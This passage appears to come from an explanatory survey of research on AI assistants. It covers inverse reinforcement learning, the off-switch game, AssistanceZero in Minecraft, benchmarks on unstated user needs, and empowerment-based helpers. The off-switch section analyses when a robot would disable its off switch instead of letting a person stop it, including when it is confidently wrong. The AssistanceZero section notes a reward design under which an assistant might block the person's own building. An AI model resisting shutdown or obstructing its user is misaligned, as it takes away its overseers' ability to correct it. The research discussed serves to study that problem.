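Someone working alone would make two staples, but the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make nothing else. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 in value and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but a robot that learns this way gives them a reason to act differently.

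The researchers also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. A robot using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did better after a demonstration designed to teach than after an expert demonstration that collected the most reward. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration also visited other good areas.

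Doing nothing can be informative too. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient when that would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. Someone cooking alone would waste time by waiting.

These results assume that both players know how to interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the best joint plan. If Alice stops cooking because her phone rings, an assistant that expects her to be teaching may mistake the pause for a signal.

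### The off-switch argument

An assistant that is unsure what Alice wants also has a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

In the earlier cleaning-spray example, continuing was worth 2 if the spray was harmless and −2 if it ruined the wood. The table shows the robot's expected value from acting at once and from letting Alice decide.

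| Robot's suspicion that the spray is harmful | Act at once | Alice decides and is never wrong | Alice decides and is noisily rational (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| 1% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.74 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

If Alice is never wrong, she stops the robot exactly when stopping is better for her. The robot can't lose by leaving the decision to her, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Deferring to her helps only because her decision depends on what the spray would do. A power cut would also stop the robot, but it would be no more likely when the spray was harmful, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

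The third column shows a serious weakness in the argument. The benefit of letting Alice decide shrinks from 1 to 0.02 as the robot's estimated chance of being wrong falls from 50% to 1%, and it disappears when the robot is certain it is right. If Alice sometimes makes mistakes, the benefit becomes a loss well before that. At β = 1 she makes the wrong decision 12% of the time. Both kinds of mistake lower the payoff by 2, so letting her decide is better only if the robot thinks its own chance of being wrong is above 12%.

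The robot's confidence is sometimes justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the robot compares Alice's error rate with its estimate of its own, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose half of all such sprays ruin the wood, and the robot puts the risk at 1%. It expects 1.96 from acting at once, so it disables the switch. Acting is actually worth 0 on average, and letting Alice decide would have been worth 0.76. The robot therefore sees the least reason to accept correction when it is confidently wrong.

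*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though. The robot in the table is uncertain at 10% suspicion but still prefers to act at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything. The researchers also note that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

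All of this concerns the robot's incentives, and in the simplest version of the game, disabling the switch carries no penalty. A penalty of 0.05 would change the robot's choice at 10% suspicion, but not at 1%. If the switch has to work however confident the robot becomes, it needs some protection besides the robot's own doubt.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct action adds 1 to the score and an incorrect one subtracts 1.

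The assistant can't ask questions in words. But mistakes are easy to reverse, so placing a block is worthwhile in itself when the assistant is more than 50% confident that it's right. Some actions also require little knowledge of the goal. For example, once the person has outlined the foundations, the assistant can dig them out without knowing what the roof will look like.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building to earn the reward itself.

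AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The program then simulates possible sequences of actions from these estimates and picks a good one. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

It also needed a good model of human behaviour to train with. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Models that assumed people were nearly optimal had finished 99–100%, and the best model that only imitated people had finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, and the assistant was trained with that one.

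They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The first predicts what the person will do next and does it when confident, like autocomplete. The second starts from the first and learns to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
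| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks.

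This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but weaker evidence that they are better than current methods for training language models. The imitator learned from only nine sessions with an expert helper, and the researchers didn't test full RLHF because it doesn't fit the building task well.

The training also depended on knowing the right answer. Because the program scored each block against the real blueprint, the assistant couldn't gain anything by making a bad wall look good. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models similarly, by giving a simulated user a hidden task and having another model judge whether the assistant completed it. This should reward useful clarifying questions, but its success would depend on the quality of the simulated user and the judge.

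### How language-model agents handle unstated needs

Sometimes the assistant can find the answer without asking anyone. If checking carries a penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.2 for asking, and answers the question just as well, the assistant should check unless it is more than 99.8% sure of its estimate.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents do this by giving 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone, each with requirements that the user hadn't stated but the agent could discover. In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone is set to stereo, with the sound shifted heavily to the right. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent therefore has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes.

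| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V3p1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |

These scores date from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. Newer models don't always do better on this test, though. GPT-5.1 scored 20.5%, less than half of GPT-5's score.

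The scores also make agents look worse than they would in everyday use, because the test includes only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. The kinds of mistake agents made are more informative than the scores. Agents often acted without looking around first, turned on a main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary. They weren't allowed to ask questions, so the test measures how well they investigate, but not whether they know when to ask.

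In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a step where the agent considers what the person really needs before it looks anything up. For example, someone in the simulated town who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA uses a language model to estimate the gap between the literal question and the likely need, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger gap allows the agent to look up more private information about the characters, such as their mood or availability.

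| Agent | Share of unstated needs covered | Average number of lookups |
|---|---|---|
| The same tools, without intent inference | 0.733 | 1.11 |
| AURA | 0.804 | 1.75 |
| AURA, using the gap only to limit lookups | 0.827 | 1.20 |

An agent that answered only the literal question, without looking anything up, scored 0.223. The full version of AURA also suggests which tools to use, which made it slightly worse. It sometimes chose a plausible but less useful tool, such as one that lists who is nearby instead of one that shows whether Lin Wei is busy.

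The size of the gap was a poor guide to how much looking things up would help. Queries with larger gaps benefited less, often because the simpler agent already handled them well. Li and colleagues therefore use the score to decide when the agent should look things up, not to estimate how much doing so will help. The act-or-ask rule needs an estimate of that benefit.

Covering more needs didn't clearly make the answers better. When eight people compared AURA with the agent without intent inference, they rated AURA's answers significantly lower for factual accuracy and found no significant advantage on the other three measures. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long and contained more unsupported details. The researchers also wrote all the queries and used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as both agent and judge, so the gain in coverage may not carry over to real users.

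An agent can also fail to act on an intention that its own model has already registered. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied people who share something they made, such as a birdhouse. Some want it recognised as an achievement, and others want criticism. The messages ended identically in both cases, and only the sentence before the ending showed what the person wanted.

Kwon trained a simple classifier to read a person's intention from a model's internal state just before it replied. The classifier was right 100% of the time for all six models, even with wordings it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Yet when people wanted recognition, three of the models responded appropriately only 57–65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three responded appropriately 82–93% of the time.

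Kwon then pushed the internal state of those three weaker models in the direction associated with wanting recognition, much as UPSHIFT does with a user's preferences. This raised their scores to 85–98%. In one model, an explicit instruction about the person's intention worked about as well, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score from 65% to 45%.

These cases didn't need a clarifying question, since the information was already there. But the adjustment isn't a ready-made solution, because in two of the models it also removed most of the criticism that other people had explicitly requested. The six models were small (at most 14 billion parameters) and much older than current ones. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model also detected the intention and acted on it 77–78% of the time, so the failure may be less common in today's best models.

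### Helping without estimating a goal

If guessing a goal is risky and asking is a nuisance, an assistant could instead make it easier for Alice to pursue whatever goal she has. For example, if boxes block the doors in her hall, the assistant can move them without knowing which room she wants to enter.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much their actions influence what happens next. If every door is blocked, Alice stays in the hall whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0. If two doors are open and she uses them equally often, her choice settles one yes-or-no question about where she ends up, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With four open doors used equally often, it is 2 bits.

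The researchers prove a link between empowerment and reward for a noisily rational person, when the assistant looks far enough ahead:

square root of empowerment ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

Raising the left side therefore raises the minimum the person can expect on average. But this average treats all possible outcomes as equally likely goals, even though Alice is more likely to want tea than to want the kettle in the bath.

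They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare food together. The table shows the scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

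The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the comparison is weak evidence against estimating goals in general. The version of reward inference it included was hardly better than acting at random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Also, a program trained to imitate people played the human's part, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits their choice of holidays. Alice also gave up an option when she threw out her ashtray, and an assistant that only tried to keep her options open might buy her a new one. Empowerment also depends on how she behaves. If both doors are open but she uses the kitchen door nine times out of ten, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.47, even though she is still free to use the other door.

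In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use this dependence on behaviour in a coding assistant. When a programmer's next words are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write them. It should stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The method finds that point by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens and keeping the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold.

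Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%. Multiplying them in turn gives 95%, 86%, 77% and 31%, so the assistant suggests the first three tokens and leaves the fourth to the programmer. It still has to predict what the programmer will do, but it doesn't have to guess what the whole program is for or interrupt them with a question.

In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted those suggestions at a 31% higher rate. They therefore accepted roughly a fifth fewer suggestions in total, but they deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. The method suits code well because much of it is routine. A predictable action can still be important, though. Alice very predictably smokes after dinner, but an assistant shouldn't light her cigarette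 for her.

Empowering one person can also leave someone else with fewer options. If the assistant clears Alice's door by pushing the boxes in front of her flatmate's, Alice's empowerment rises and the flatmate's falls. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure the harm as follows:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

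The reference could be an assistant that acts at random. The researchers proved that the bystander loses overall if the trained assistant makes enough of these trade-offs to outweigh any benefits it brings the bystander elsewhere. They then generated many small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions.

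The wide range of rates matters more than the highest or lowest rate, because the researchers designed these worlds to reveal the problem and the simulated bystanders couldn't adapt or complain. With the same layouts, the rate varied greatly depending on what the assistant was trained to do. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, because it could sometimes help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

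Assistants that estimate goals can cause the same problem. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. The assistant may have understood the manager perfectly, and asking the manager to confirm the bookings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rest of the team would object, not the manager.
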